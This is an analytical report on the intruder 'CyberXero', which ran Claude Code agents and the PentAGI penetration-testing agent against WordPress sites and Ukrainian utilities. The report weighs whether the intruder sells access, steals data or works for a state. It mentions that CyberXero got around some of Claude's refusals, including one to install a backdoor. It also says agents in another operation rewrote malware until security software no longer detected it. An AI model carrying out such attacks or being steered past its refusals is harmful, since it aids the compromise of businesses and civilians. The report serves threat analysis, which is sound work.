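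Splitting the work across machines like this helps an intruder keep control of existing victims. Scanning thousands of websites attracts attention, and defenders soon block the address it comes from. If the scanner is a separate machine, the intruder loses only that machine, which is cheap to replace. CyberXero lost much of this benefit by leaving the workstation's folder open to anyone, because its contents led SOCRadar to the rest of the setup.

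The published descriptions don't specify which campaign each machine was used for. The workstation is the most likely to have been used for both, because its AI agents handled scanning as well as reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in. The scanner fits the automated campaign better. Cobalt Strike would have been more useful against an energy company, because it helps an intruder move between computers on a network, whereas a web shell is usually enough to control a small shop's website. This division is a guess based on the tools' usual purposes, and CyberXero may have used them differently.

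### What the AI did and what the operator did

CyberXero used AI in two places. On the workstation, Claude Code worked with 51 specialised agents on scanning, reconnaissance, exploit chaining and post-exploitation. Exploit chaining means combining flaws so that exploiting one makes it possible to exploit the next. Post-exploitation is whatever an intruder does after getting in, such as searching for passwords or data. A specialised agent typically just has a narrow set of instructions and tools, so using 51 of them is less unusual than it sounds.

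On the Cobalt Strike team server, CyberXero ran PentAGI, an open-source agent that carries out penetration tests with little human help. CyberXero connected it to Cobalt Strike to generate payloads and carry out attacks. Anyone can download PentAGI and run it on their own server, so its developers can't cut off a criminal who uses it. An AI provider probably could have cut off CyberXero, because its copy of PentAGI used an API to send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The Hacker News doesn't name the provider. It could be Anthropic, but if it was another company, that company may also have records of what CyberXero did.

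CyberXero's use of PentAGI may also be a clue to its standing among criminals. BushidoToken (2026), a researcher who tracks ransomware campaigns daily, lists PentAGI in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* among several AI attack tools now in criminal use. The article reports that newer and lower-tier groups are trying such tools, while affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin are conspicuously absent. One of the newer groups, WhiteArmor, ran its AI tool from the same rented server infrastructure it had used for its public website, a mistake much like CyberXero's open folder. This is only weak evidence that CyberXero is a relative newcomer, since an experienced intruder can try new software too.

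Much of the automated campaign may have used no AI during the attacks themselves. One web shell every 1.9 seconds is too fast for a person typing but easy for an ordinary script, and criminals were attacking websites at that speed long before language models existed. A model usually needs several seconds to decide on each step, though many agents running in parallel could have matched that speed. The simplest explanation is that AI agents helped to write or start the scripts, which then did the repetitive work. Claude refused several malicious tasks, including one to install a backdoor, but CyberXero got around some of the refusals. A web shell is a type of backdoor, so with a script CyberXero would also have avoided asking the model again for each site.

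The operator's part is clearest in the targeted campaign. "Curated" implies that a person chose the Ukrainian organisations, and "manual" that a person decided how to attack them. CyberXero probably still used AI, because the agents' jobs included reconnaissance and post-exploitation. Agents probably gathered and sorted information about an energy company, and the operator read the results and chose what to try next. In the automated campaign, the operator had to choose the flaws and set up the tools, but then had little to do for each additional site.

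Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* estimates that the intruder in an earlier case used AI to carry out 80–90% of tactical operations. The intruder directed groups of Claude Code instances, which performed reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft largely on their own. There is no such estimate for CyberXero. SOCRadar's session logs might support one for the work done through Claude Code, but the logs would miss anything the operator did in another window, so the AI's share would look larger than it was.

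Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on CyberXero. In the earlier espionage case, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation. It also described a Russian operation against Ukraine in September 2026, which is easy to confuse with CyberXero's because both involved Claude. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that the operation targeted government agencies and drone manufacturers, and that Anthropic's identification of the group was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK have linked to Russian intelligence. The group's agents went further than CyberXero's are reported to have gone. InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026) describes how, when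 security software detected the group's malware, the agents rewrote it and released new versions until the software no longer recognised it.

Anthropic said it had blocked that operation and passed information to partners and government bodies. Its September report covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, which includes the first weeks of CyberXero's known activity. Anthropic may have noticed and closed some of CyberXero's accounts before SOCRadar found the folder, but there is no public sign that it did. Any such closures didn't stop CyberXero, whose campaign SOCRadar still considered active in October.

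## Whether CyberXero sells access

CyberXero could get into hundreds of websites, and by calling it a broker, SOCRadar implies that it sells that access to other criminals. Three of SOCRadar's reported findings support the label: CyberXero collected access in bulk, ran "monetisation infrastructure", and ran an automated campaign to get access and payment data. An intruder who does all this could easily be a broker, but none of these findings describes a sale.

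### The case for the label

CyberXero's tools got into 429 administration panels in one run. That is weaker evidence that it sells access than it would have been when criminals had to work on each site by hand. One person couldn't do much with 429 websites that way, so selling most of them would have made sense. But a script that places 32 web shells in about a minute could probably also add card-stealing code to checkout pages, insert spam links or send visitors to a scam. Criminals routinely use hacked websites in these ways without selling the access.

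The web shells don't settle the question either, because a card thief also needs a way back in after the owner changes a password.

The Hacker News lists "monetisation infrastructure" among CyberXero's eight machines but doesn't explain what it did, so the label doesn't settle whether CyberXero sells access. Most of the other labels describe what a machine did, such as scanning or storing payloads, while this one describes only its purpose, which was to make money. It could have been an automated shop for stolen logins, a server that collected card numbers, or a site that earned money from visitors redirected there. Of these, only the shop would make CyberXero a broker.

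SOCRadar also uses the word "monetisation" broadly. Its *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that stole companies' credentials and later planted web shells on websites, and treats these as two monetisation strategies. If SOCRadar used the word the same way for CyberXero, the label could cover a server that handled only stolen data.

The aims of the automated campaign only partly support the label of initial access broker. The campaign sought access, which an attacker might sell or use, and payment data, which a pure broker doesn't need. The interest in payment data suggests a card thief.

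Glavpost comes closest to describing a sale. Citing SOCRadar, it reports that CyberXero breaks into systems and "apparently" prepares the access for resale to other attackers. SOCRadar may have seen definite evidence of this, such as a draft advertisement or a list of websites sorted by value. But the description comes right after the words "initial access broker", so Glavpost may just be explaining the term to its readers.

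### What is missing

The published accounts mention no forum listing, buyer, price or payment, and no later attack by another group on any of CyberXero's victims. News stories leave a lot out, so SOCRadar's full report may contain more. But reporters would probably have mentioned a documented sale, since it would have been the best evidence that CyberXero is a broker.

The lack of a listing counts slightly against the label "initial access broker", because SOCRadar monitors criminal forums and could compare the intruder's files with sellers' advertisements. But CyberXero could have sold under a name that isn't in the folder, or only to regular customers in private chats.

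The lack of later attacks is harder to interpret. CyberXero had been active for about three months when SOCRadar published, which is long enough for a buyer to have used some of the access. But outsiders can't look for such attacks because SOCRadar withheld the victims' names. The usual place to look is the public "leak sites" where ransomware groups name companies that refuse to pay, but most of these victims are unlikely to appear there. A small online shop often rents space on a hosting company's server, so a login to its website may not lead to any company network that a ransomware group could lock.

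For the automated campaign, a better sign of selling access would be different criminals' tools turning up on the websites CyberXero broke into. If, soon after the break-ins, one group's card-stealing code appeared on some sites and another group's spam on others, CyberXero may well have had several customers.

Glavpost reports that, as of 13 October, researchers had found no sign that anyone had sold or published the stolen database of Ukrainian records. That doesn't show whether CyberXero had sold access to websites, or even to the organisations the records came from.

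### Other businesses that fit the files

A payment-card thief would also break into online shops in bulk, leave web shells and need servers for making money, but nobody has reported any stolen cards from CyberXero's activity. Researchers usually count cards when they find them. SOCRadar traced the theft of 737,793 card numbers to a separate AI-assisted campaign, which hit three payment processors in Spain, the UK and Russia (Ahmed, 2026, *AI-Assisted Cybercrime Campaign Stole 737,793 Payment Card Numbers*). If CyberXero's folder had held many card numbers, SOCRadar would very likely have published a figure for those too.

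The card numbers could have been on another machine, though. Card-stealing code on a shop's checkout page normally sends each number to a collection server as the customer types it in. CyberXero's folder was on its workstation, so the numbers might never have passed through it. An analyst might also call a collection server monetisation infrastructure.

*Operation Fashion Weak* (2026), by the security company Sicuranext, shows how much such a server can reveal. Sicuranext found a single server behind more than a thousand fake online shops, which imitated 71 real brands. The shops offered huge discounts, took the customer's card details and then reported that the payment had failed. The server received the details of almost 10,000 people, or at least of that many cards. Examining CyberXero's monetisation servers could have shown whether there was a similar number of victims, or any at all.

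CyberXero may instead sell stolen data. At the $1 to $4 a record on SOCRadar's price index, the 628,000 Ukrainian records would be worth between $628,000 and $2.5 million, though a whole database presumably sells for much less per record. CyberXero had data to sell, but, as with brokering, nobody has reported a buyer. Selling data also poorly explains the automated campaign. Most of the records came from the targeted campaign, and someone who mainly wanted databases would have little reason to collect small websites' administration panels.

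CyberXero could also do all three. An intruder can make money from one shop's login three times, from the customer database, the card numbers and finally the sale of the login itself, and the later steps take little extra work once the intruder is in. This is probably the most realistic reading of an operation that wanted both access and payment data. It is also hard to disprove, because almost anything in the folder would fit it.

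### CloudSEK's broker

CloudSEK had better evidence for calling the Russian-speaking operator it studied a broker. The operator attacked firewalls, remote-access gateways and other equipment that companies connect directly to the internet. The folder on the operator's server held exploit code for at least a dozen flaws and lists of hundreds of thousands of target machines, divided by country. The operator sorted scan results into vulnerable, not vulnerable and unreachable, and kept the "not vulnerable" list to retry later. CloudSEK considers this typical of a broker who works through whatever is exposed, region by region.

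So far this resembles CyberXero's automated campaign, but it would fit several other kinds of criminal just as well. CloudSEK's case that the operator sold access depends on what happened after the break-ins. The operator took full control of some company networks and then stopped. The folder contained no tools for encrypting files, no extortion messages and no website for publishing stolen data. Ransomware groups later claimed some of the same organisations as victims.

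One victim was Greater Pittsburgh Orthopaedic Associates, an American healthcare provider. The operator had collected administrators' credentials there, along with a key that unlocks passwords saved on computers across the network. The ransomware group RansomHouse later claimed to have encrypted the company's data. Another victim was Martec Marine, an Italian firm that makes safety systems for ships. In January 2026 the operator forged a "golden ticket" for its network, a digital pass, valid for ten years, that lets its holder act as any user. A different ransomware group, Tengu, claimed the firm as a victim the following month.

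CloudSEK found several more cases in which a group made a claim weeks after the operator gained access, and the group was different each time. It concludes that the access "appears to change hands". This caution is appropriate because CloudSEK didn't see a sale, a price or a conversation with a buyer.

The pattern has other explanations. The operator could be an affiliate who works with several ransomware groups and keeps the encryption tools on another machine. The groups could also have broken in independently, since most of the exploits were public and the vulnerable equipment was easy to find. CloudSEK doesn't say how many organisations the operator compromised in total, so it's hard to tell how many matches would have occurred by chance. If the operator had got into thousands of networks, ransomware groups would have hit a few of them anyway.

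Access can also change hands without a sale. Sicuranext found that rival criminal groups were fighting over the fake-shop server and had repeatedly hacked each other. If an intruder leaves a folder of working passwords open to the internet, anyone who finds it can take them for free. That applies to both CyberXero and CloudSEK's operator, so even a later attack on one of CyberXero's victims wouldn't prove that the attacker had paid for access.

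Brokering is still the best explanation for CloudSEK's cases. Chance could explain one or two matches, but it is a less convincing explanation for many, particularly when each claim comes within weeks. The missing encryption tools make it less likely that the attacker was a ransomware affiliate. CloudSEK gathered this evidence without witnessing a sale, and SOCRadar could run the same comparison for any CyberXero victim large enough to interest a ransomware group.

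CloudSEK was less consistent about the operator's other activity. The operator stole source code from Ukrainian defence and aerospace organisations and captured hundreds of images from security cameras in Ukraine. In its summary, CloudSEK says that a criminal contractor selling to state buyers best explains this. In its closing assessment, it says that the folder can't show whether the operator was following a state's orders, working under contract or selling the results afterwards. The closing assessment is better supported, because no later ransomware claims or similar evidence connected this material with a buyer. Good evidence that the operator sells access to company networks doesn't show that they sold this material too.

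### WP-SHELLSTORM

SOCRadar's case against WP-SHELLSTORM more closely resembles its case against CyberXero. On 11 June 2026 SOCRadar found another open directory, this time on a rented server in the US, with 434 files that included web shells, exploit scripts, scan results and the operator's command history. It described the group behind the directory as professional and financially motivated, and called it a "webshell access brokerage operation".

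The group ran a mass campaign and a targeted one from the same server. The mass campaign used a list of more than 1.4 million domains and exploits for 27 flaws, mostly in WordPress plugins and other website software. SOCRadar counted more than 5,700 active web shells. These numbers are far larger than those from CyberXero's one reported run, but the method was much the same.

The precise campaign took place over two days in early May. The group broke into 11 systems at nine organisations through Nacos, a program that stores settings for a company's other software. A flaw known since 2021 let anyone skip the login by sending a request that appeared to come from another Nacos server. The group copied 613 configuration files, which contained database passwords from nine victims, cloud credentials from five and private keys for the payment service Alipay from two. Some Nacos settings also include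 the password for a program that schedules jobs on other machines, so one break-in can give an intruder control of many servers.

SOCRadar's *WP-SHELLSTORM*, a summary page about the group, calls the two campaigns parallel but also dates the precise one a month earlier. SOCRadar thinks the earlier campaign was a "funding round", in which the group stole valuable credentials to pay for the web shell business it started five weeks later. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the group having sold or otherwise profited from the credentials, and SOCRadar reports no proceeds. It would also fit CyberXero less well, because CyberXero ran its two campaigns at the same time.

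The closest thing to a customer in SOCRadar's account of WP-SHELLSTORM is someone who used an IP address in Taiwan to make 42,488 requests to the exposed server and systematically download the group's tools. SOCRadar says this could have been a customer, a second operator or a researcher who had found the same folder. A customer seems the least likely of the three, because someone buying access to websites would want the web shells' addresses and passwords and have little use for the whole toolkit.

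Other evidence suggests that the group was using its access as well as, or instead of, selling it. Just after the operator tested the download of a malicious package, 24 machines downloaded it within one second. SOCRadar takes this as a sign of an active botnet, a network of compromised machines under one controller. A broker might install malware to keep access working until a sale, but sending commands to the machines suggests that the group had its own use for them.

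SOCRadar was much more careful about the group's identity than about its business. It treated a name that appeared in both campaigns as circumstantial because "chen" is a common Chinese surname. But its report includes no buyer, listing or price. Some evidence of sales may have been lost, since the group deleted log entries after SOCRadar first looked at them in July. Still, SOCRadar was evidently willing to call a financially motivated group with thousands of web shells an access broker without reporting any sales. It may have applied a similar standard to CyberXero three months later.

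### Counting web shells

Even the number of web shells WP-SHELLSTORM had to sell is uncertain. SOCRadar reports 5,700 active web shells, but it also attributes more than 17,000 "confirmed" shells to a flaw in one plugin, Breeze Cache. Another research team counted about 25,195 compromised sites.

The larger numbers most likely include every successful break-in, while 5,700 is the number of web shells that still worked. Shells can stop working when owners update their sites, hosting companies remove malicious files, or rival intruders delete them. Several shells on the same site can't explain the gap, because there would then be more shells than sites. SOCRadar didn't test the shells by logging in to them, so "active" probably means that the group's own tools had recorded a reply from them.

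If this explanation is right, fewer than a quarter of the compromised sites still had a working shell when someone last checked. A broker can only sell access that works, so a count of break-ins greatly overstates what it has to sell. At the same rate, CyberXero would have had about seven working shells left from its run of 32. The true number could easily be higher or lower, depending on how soon it sold them and how closely the owners watched their sites.

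The yield also varied enormously between flaws.

| Software attacked | Targets | Web shells | Shells per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze Cache, a WordPress plugin (WP-SHELLSTORM) | Over 45,000 | Over 17,000 | About 38 |
| ThemeREX Addons, a WordPress plugin (WP-SHELLSTORM) | 46,600 | 3,378 | 7.2 |
| JCE, an add-on for the website software Joomla (WP-SHELLSTORM) | Over 560,000 | 77 | 0.01 |
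| WordPress sites in one reported run (CyberXero) | 4,708 | 32 | 0.7 |

CyberXero's 0.7 is unremarkable on this scale. A different flaw might have produced fifty times as many web shells from the same number of targets.

### How well the automated campaign fits

The automated campaign fits the broker model well up to the point of sale, and it makes commercial sense. Nobody has published a price for CyberXero's logins, but if each sold for the $5 to $50 that criminals pay for a log of stolen passwords, logins to the 429 panels would bring in about $2,100 to $21,500. Many would not sell, so the real income would be lower, but an operator with automated tools could repeat the run every day.

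CyberXero could make more money by keeping access to the busiest shops and selling logins to the rest. The login to a busy shop might sell for $50, but its checkout page could yield hundreds of card numbers, at prices starting at about $5 each.

SOCRadar's opinion deserves some weight because its researchers have read the session logs, which few outsiders have. If the logs show CyberXero asking its AI agents to value websites or write advertisements for them, they would be good evidence that it planned to sell access. Judging by the public evidence, CyberXero probably intended to sell at least some of the access it gained in the automated campaign. Nothing public shows that it had sold any, and card theft could just as well be its main source of income.

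## Why an access broker would target Ukrainian energy companies

A broker who sells cheap website logins makes money by selling a lot of them. CyberXero's tools could collect hundreds in one run, but CyberXero also manually targeted a few energy and infrastructure organisations in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

Prices help explain the difference in effort. If website logins sell for $5 to $50, one $3,000 foothold in a company's network is worth 60 to 600 of them. AI agents also reduce the manual work. If they collect and sort the information, one operator might need only a few days to study seven companies.

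The choice of country and industry is harder to explain, because plenty of companies elsewhere are richer and no better defended. CyberXero may have wanted customer data or access that sells for more. It may have been working for a Russian state service, or have wanted to hurt Ukraine. Some of these motives could easily go together.

### Access that sells for more

Access to a large energy company could be worth a lot. SOCRadar's price index lists access to large enterprises at prices reaching six figures, and a company that has to keep homes warm is under pressure to pay a ransom quickly. The timing would also have suited a buyer, since CyberXero was active from July to early October, just before Ukraine's heating season.

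A broker in Russia would face little legal risk for targeting Ukrainian companies. Russian-speaking criminals traditionally avoided victims in former Soviet countries, partly so that the local police would leave them alone. The security company Trend Micro reports that geopolitical unrest has changed relations and trust between criminals in different Russian-speaking countries, and that Western countries have difficulty getting servers in Russia taken down. Ukrainian police can expect even less help from Moscow during the war. This lower risk applies to every Ukrainian company, so it doesn't explain why a broker would choose energy companies in particular.

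The main problem with this explanation is the difficulty of finding a buyer. A Ukrainian utility, especially a state-owned one, would find it politically very hard to pay a ransom to a Russian-speaking gang in wartime. Ransomware groups presumably know this and would offer less for access than they would for a Western company of the same size. A Russian intelligence service might well pay a premium, but CyberXero would then be selling to the Russian state.

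If CyberXero wanted to sell access to energy companies, its files should include administrator passwords for the companies' internal networks and a way to keep that access. They might also include notes for a sales listing, such as a victim's revenue. The press accounts mention none of this. They describe reconnaissance on seven energy and utility companies but no confirmed break-in, so CyberXero may have had no access to sell.

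CyberXero did get into the heating provider in Kharkiv, but copying hundreds of thousands of records there looks odd for a broker. Taking that much data can set off alarms, and if the company notices, the access may be worthless before anyone buys it.

### Customer data

The simplest explanation for CyberXero's largest known theft is that it wanted personal data, since Glavpost reports that databases like the heating provider's mostly end up with fraudsters. A utility serves a large share of a city's homes, and its customers are used to hearing from it about money. Many utilities probably also spend less on security than banks do.

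This explanation includes a reason to choose Ukraine that is unrelated to the war. Kharkiv is a largely Russian-speaking city, so a Russian-speaking fraudster could call its residents directly. This would be much harder in Poland or the Netherlands, where CyberXero also had victims.

Someone stealing data would probably keep whole tables of customers, perhaps with scripts to clean and sort them, and eventually advertise the data. The 564,073 subscriber records look like a whole table. Nobody has reported an advertisement, but the thief might be waiting to sell the data or might use it instead. The records also may not include phone numbers, in which case fraudsters would first have to match the names with another leaked database.

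The login logs fit slightly less well, but this isn't a serious objection because intruders often copy everything they can reach and sort it later.

The national grid operator is harder to explain as a target. It carries electricity in bulk to regional distributors and large users and doesn't bill households, so it has no list of household customers to steal. The country's largest private energy group, which CyberXero also studied, sells electricity to households and is a much better fit. CyberXero may have looked at the grid operator simply because it is one of Ukraine's best-known energy companies. An AI agent asked for a list of Ukrainian energy companies would almost certainly include it.

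### Work for a Russian state service

Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power grid, and its hackers are interested in the companies that run the grid. In June 2026, a month before CyberXero's first known activity, the security company ESET detected malware from the espionage group UAC-0099 at a Ukrainian energy company. ESET believes the group is probably working in Russia's interests (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian-aligned spies upgrade malware used in attacks on Ukrainian transport, energy firms*).

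In September 2025, Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, wiped the systems of a Ukrainian logistics firm. UAC-0099 had already broken into the firm and installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Linked Hackers Used New Mesh Network Backdoor in Destructive Ukraine Attack* (2026). SSSCIP, the Ukrainian government's cyber security agency, describes attackers who use a break-in as a foothold for later operations. Some return to old victims, possibly to check whether stolen passwords still work.

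A state service could pay a criminal to do this groundwork. The service would have an obvious interest in the grid operator, whereas a data thief would not. The choice of targets also slightly supports this explanation, because it matches one of Cisco Talos's signs of a state team.

Russian intelligence services would not need CyberXero, because they already have their own groups that break into many Ukrainian organisations. They might still use a criminal because doing so is cheap and easy to deny.

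If CyberXero had a state customer, the folder might contain a target list, questions from someone else, network diagrams, engineering documents, staff emails, or signs that CyberXero was keeping access hidden for later use. The published accounts mention none of these. Russian intelligence could probably use the names and addresses of people in a city close to the front, but the same is true of almost any Ukrainian database, so the data's usefulness is poor evidence that Russia asked for it.

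SOCRadar does not appear to have linked CyberXero to the Russian state. The attribution in The Hacker News is to a Russian-speaking, financially motivated broker, with no mention of a government. SOCRadar may have looked for a link and found none, or it may not have addressed the question. A Russian state operation against Ukraine's grid would be bigger news than a broker, so SOCRadar would very likely have reported it prominently if it had good evidence of one.

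The operator's language and targets can't fill the gap, because they would fit a data thief or a broker about as well.

### Politics

CyberXero may simply support Russia's war. That would explain why it put work into companies that offered no obvious profit, including the grid operator.

But hackers with a political cause usually want attention. In early December 2026, hackers replaced the homepage of DTEK Kyiv Electricity Networks with a propaganda image while residents were relying on the site during long power cuts. They added a banner naming Matryoshka 424, a pro-Russian hacktivist alliance, and a link to its Telegram channel (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). The alliance has also published data it says it stole.

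If CyberXero were politically motivated, it would probably have left something like a draft statement, a defaced website or a leak. It had the records of hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians, and publishing them would have embarrassed the heating provider and frightened its customers. By mid-October, there was no sign that it had published them. It is hard to see what a propagandist would gain by waiting, though CyberXero may have been saving the data for a better moment.

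A secondary political motive is much harder to rule out. Someone who mainly wants money may still prefer to take it from Ukrainians, or feel less guilty about doing so. The only trace might be a remark in the AI session logs or a private chat. Such a motive would help explain why CyberXero chose Ukraine, but not how it expected to make money there.

### How researchers found state links in other cases

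Like CyberXero, GREYVIBE combines signs of ordinary crime with Ukrainian targets. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, describes it as a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian military, government, civilian and business victims since at least August 2025. The group sent emails in the name of a Ukrainian energy company, among others, and set up fake adult-club websites that infected visitors' phones and computers. The victims included Ukrainian combatants. The phone spyware collected contacts, call logs and the last known location.

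WithSecure has high confidence that this activity aligns with Russian state interests. Its evidence was unusually good because flaws in one of GREYVIBE's programs exposed part of the system behind it. This let WithSecure watch the operators copy files, take screenshots and steal Telegram and WhatsApp data over an extended period. Their activity also matched Moscow working hours, whereas the Russian-speaking broker that CloudSEK studied was busiest in the evening. Office hours are only weak evidence of a salaried job, since a self-employed criminal may keep them too.

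On a few machines, GREYVIBE also installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses a victim's computer to earn money for the intruder. A basic version of its malware appeared in criminal campaigns that seemed otherwise unrelated. From these and other signs, WithSecure concluded with moderate confidence that the group had ties to cybercrime. It could not determine how the group was related to the Russian state, which might have absorbed some criminals, given orders to an independent group or put together a mixed team.

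GREYVIBE shows that an interest in money doesn't rule out a state link. But WithSecure judged the group mainly by whom it attacked and what it did on their machines, and nobody has reported that CyberXero stole soldiers' messages or locations. It means little that the heating provider and many victims of the fake adult clubs were in Kharkiv, because it is Ukraine's second-largest city and close to the front. Working hours would be easy to compare, because SOCRadar has CyberXero's session logs, which should show when the operator was typing.

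ESET's work on two other Russian groups, Gamaredon and Turla, describes a hand-over between state teams. In February 2025, a Gamaredon tool restarted Turla's backdoor, Kazuar, on a machine in Ukraine, according to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's research site. In April and June, other Gamaredon tools installed a version called Kazuar v2. ESET concluded with high confidence that the groups were collaborating. According to SecurityWeek, ESET thought it unlikely that Turla had copied Gamaredon's methods or that Gamaredon had its own access to Kazuar.

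The two groups divide the work much as a broker and a selective buyer would. Gamaredon compromises hundreds, if not thousands, of machines. ESET had detected Turla on only seven machines in Ukraine that year, according to Channel Post MEA's *Gamaredon–Turla Alliance Targets High-Profile Ukrainian Entities in Coordinated Campaign*. ESET thinks Turla wants only machines with highly sensitive intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian State Hackers Collaborate in Attacks Against Ukraine* reported that both groups had recently concentrated on Ukraine's defence sector. Neither group needs to pay the other, because both belong to the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, though to different centres.

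Researchers had already attributed both groups to the FSB, so that link didn't depend on the hand-over. The equivalent evidence for CyberXero would be malware from a known state group on a machine that CyberXero had broken into first, and nobody has reported any. But SOCRadar worked from the intruder's folder, while ESET found its evidence on victims' machines, so the four Ukrainian organisations whose data CyberXero stole are better placed than SOCRadar to look for such malware.

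GTG-20006 is the most obvious comparison to CyberXero, because it also used Claude Code against Ukrainian targets. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for an operation it reported in September 2026, whose agents rewrote malware until security software no longer recognised it. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the group attacked more than 20 organisations. They included intelligence services, military bodies, defence contractors and diplomatic missions, according to Kitson (2026) in *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine*.

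The thefts look like espionage, because a criminal would struggle to sell most of what the group took to anyone but a government or an arms maker. The group took mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and the software for one drone's machine vision system. It also got into the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. To spread its malware, it hacked at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected guests' devices. These details come from the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *Anthropic: хакери Midnight Blizzard автоматизували атаки на Україну через Claude Code* (2026).

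The other evidence for a state link is the group's resemblance to Midnight Blizzard, though Kitson goes further and calls the attackers Midnight Blizzard.

CyberXero's file has no close equivalent. Any telephone fraudster could use a heating company's customer list, and nobody has reported a match between CyberXero's methods and those of a known state group. Claude Code is a commercial product, so its use in both operations is very weak evidence of a link. Anthropic could check for one by comparing the accounts behind the two sets of sessions.

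A playful alias doesn't show whether someone is a criminal or a spy either. One GTG-20006 operator went by "JackPoterz", and GREYVIBE's developers used names such as "cuteuwu" in their early work.

CloudSEK's broker, who later turned to Ukrainian defence targets, had a more distinctive method than CyberXero. In July 2026, two Dutch intelligence services warned that Russian state actors were breaking into security cameras to find military vehicles and their cargo. The broker's folder contained images from Ukrainian cameras, and CloudSEK described the work as state-linked partly because those images matched the warning. Stealing a utility's customer database is too common a crime to support a similar argument about CyberXero.

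### How well the targeted campaign fits

The targeted campaign only partly fits what an access broker would do. A broker would have reason to start it, because access to an energy company should sell for far more than a website login. But CyberXero isn't known to have got into any of the seven energy and utility companies it studied. The customer database it took from the heating provider would be much more useful to someone who sells or exploits personal data than to someone who sells access.

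The simplest explanation is that CyberXero had a second business in stolen data. It could have run both businesses for money, looking for access and databases at the same companies and taking whatever it found. The grid operator is still an odd target for a data thief, but studying one more company takes little effort, particularly when agents do much of the reading.

A state customer would explain the interest in the grid operator better than a second criminal business would, but it would not explain the theft from the heating provider as well. It would also involve another party, for which there is no published evidence. A state customer is therefore less likely, but the evidence is thin enough that a single file could change that assessment. A message asking CyberXero for the grid operator's network diagrams would change it, and engineering documents in the data from the other three Ukrainian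 victims might.
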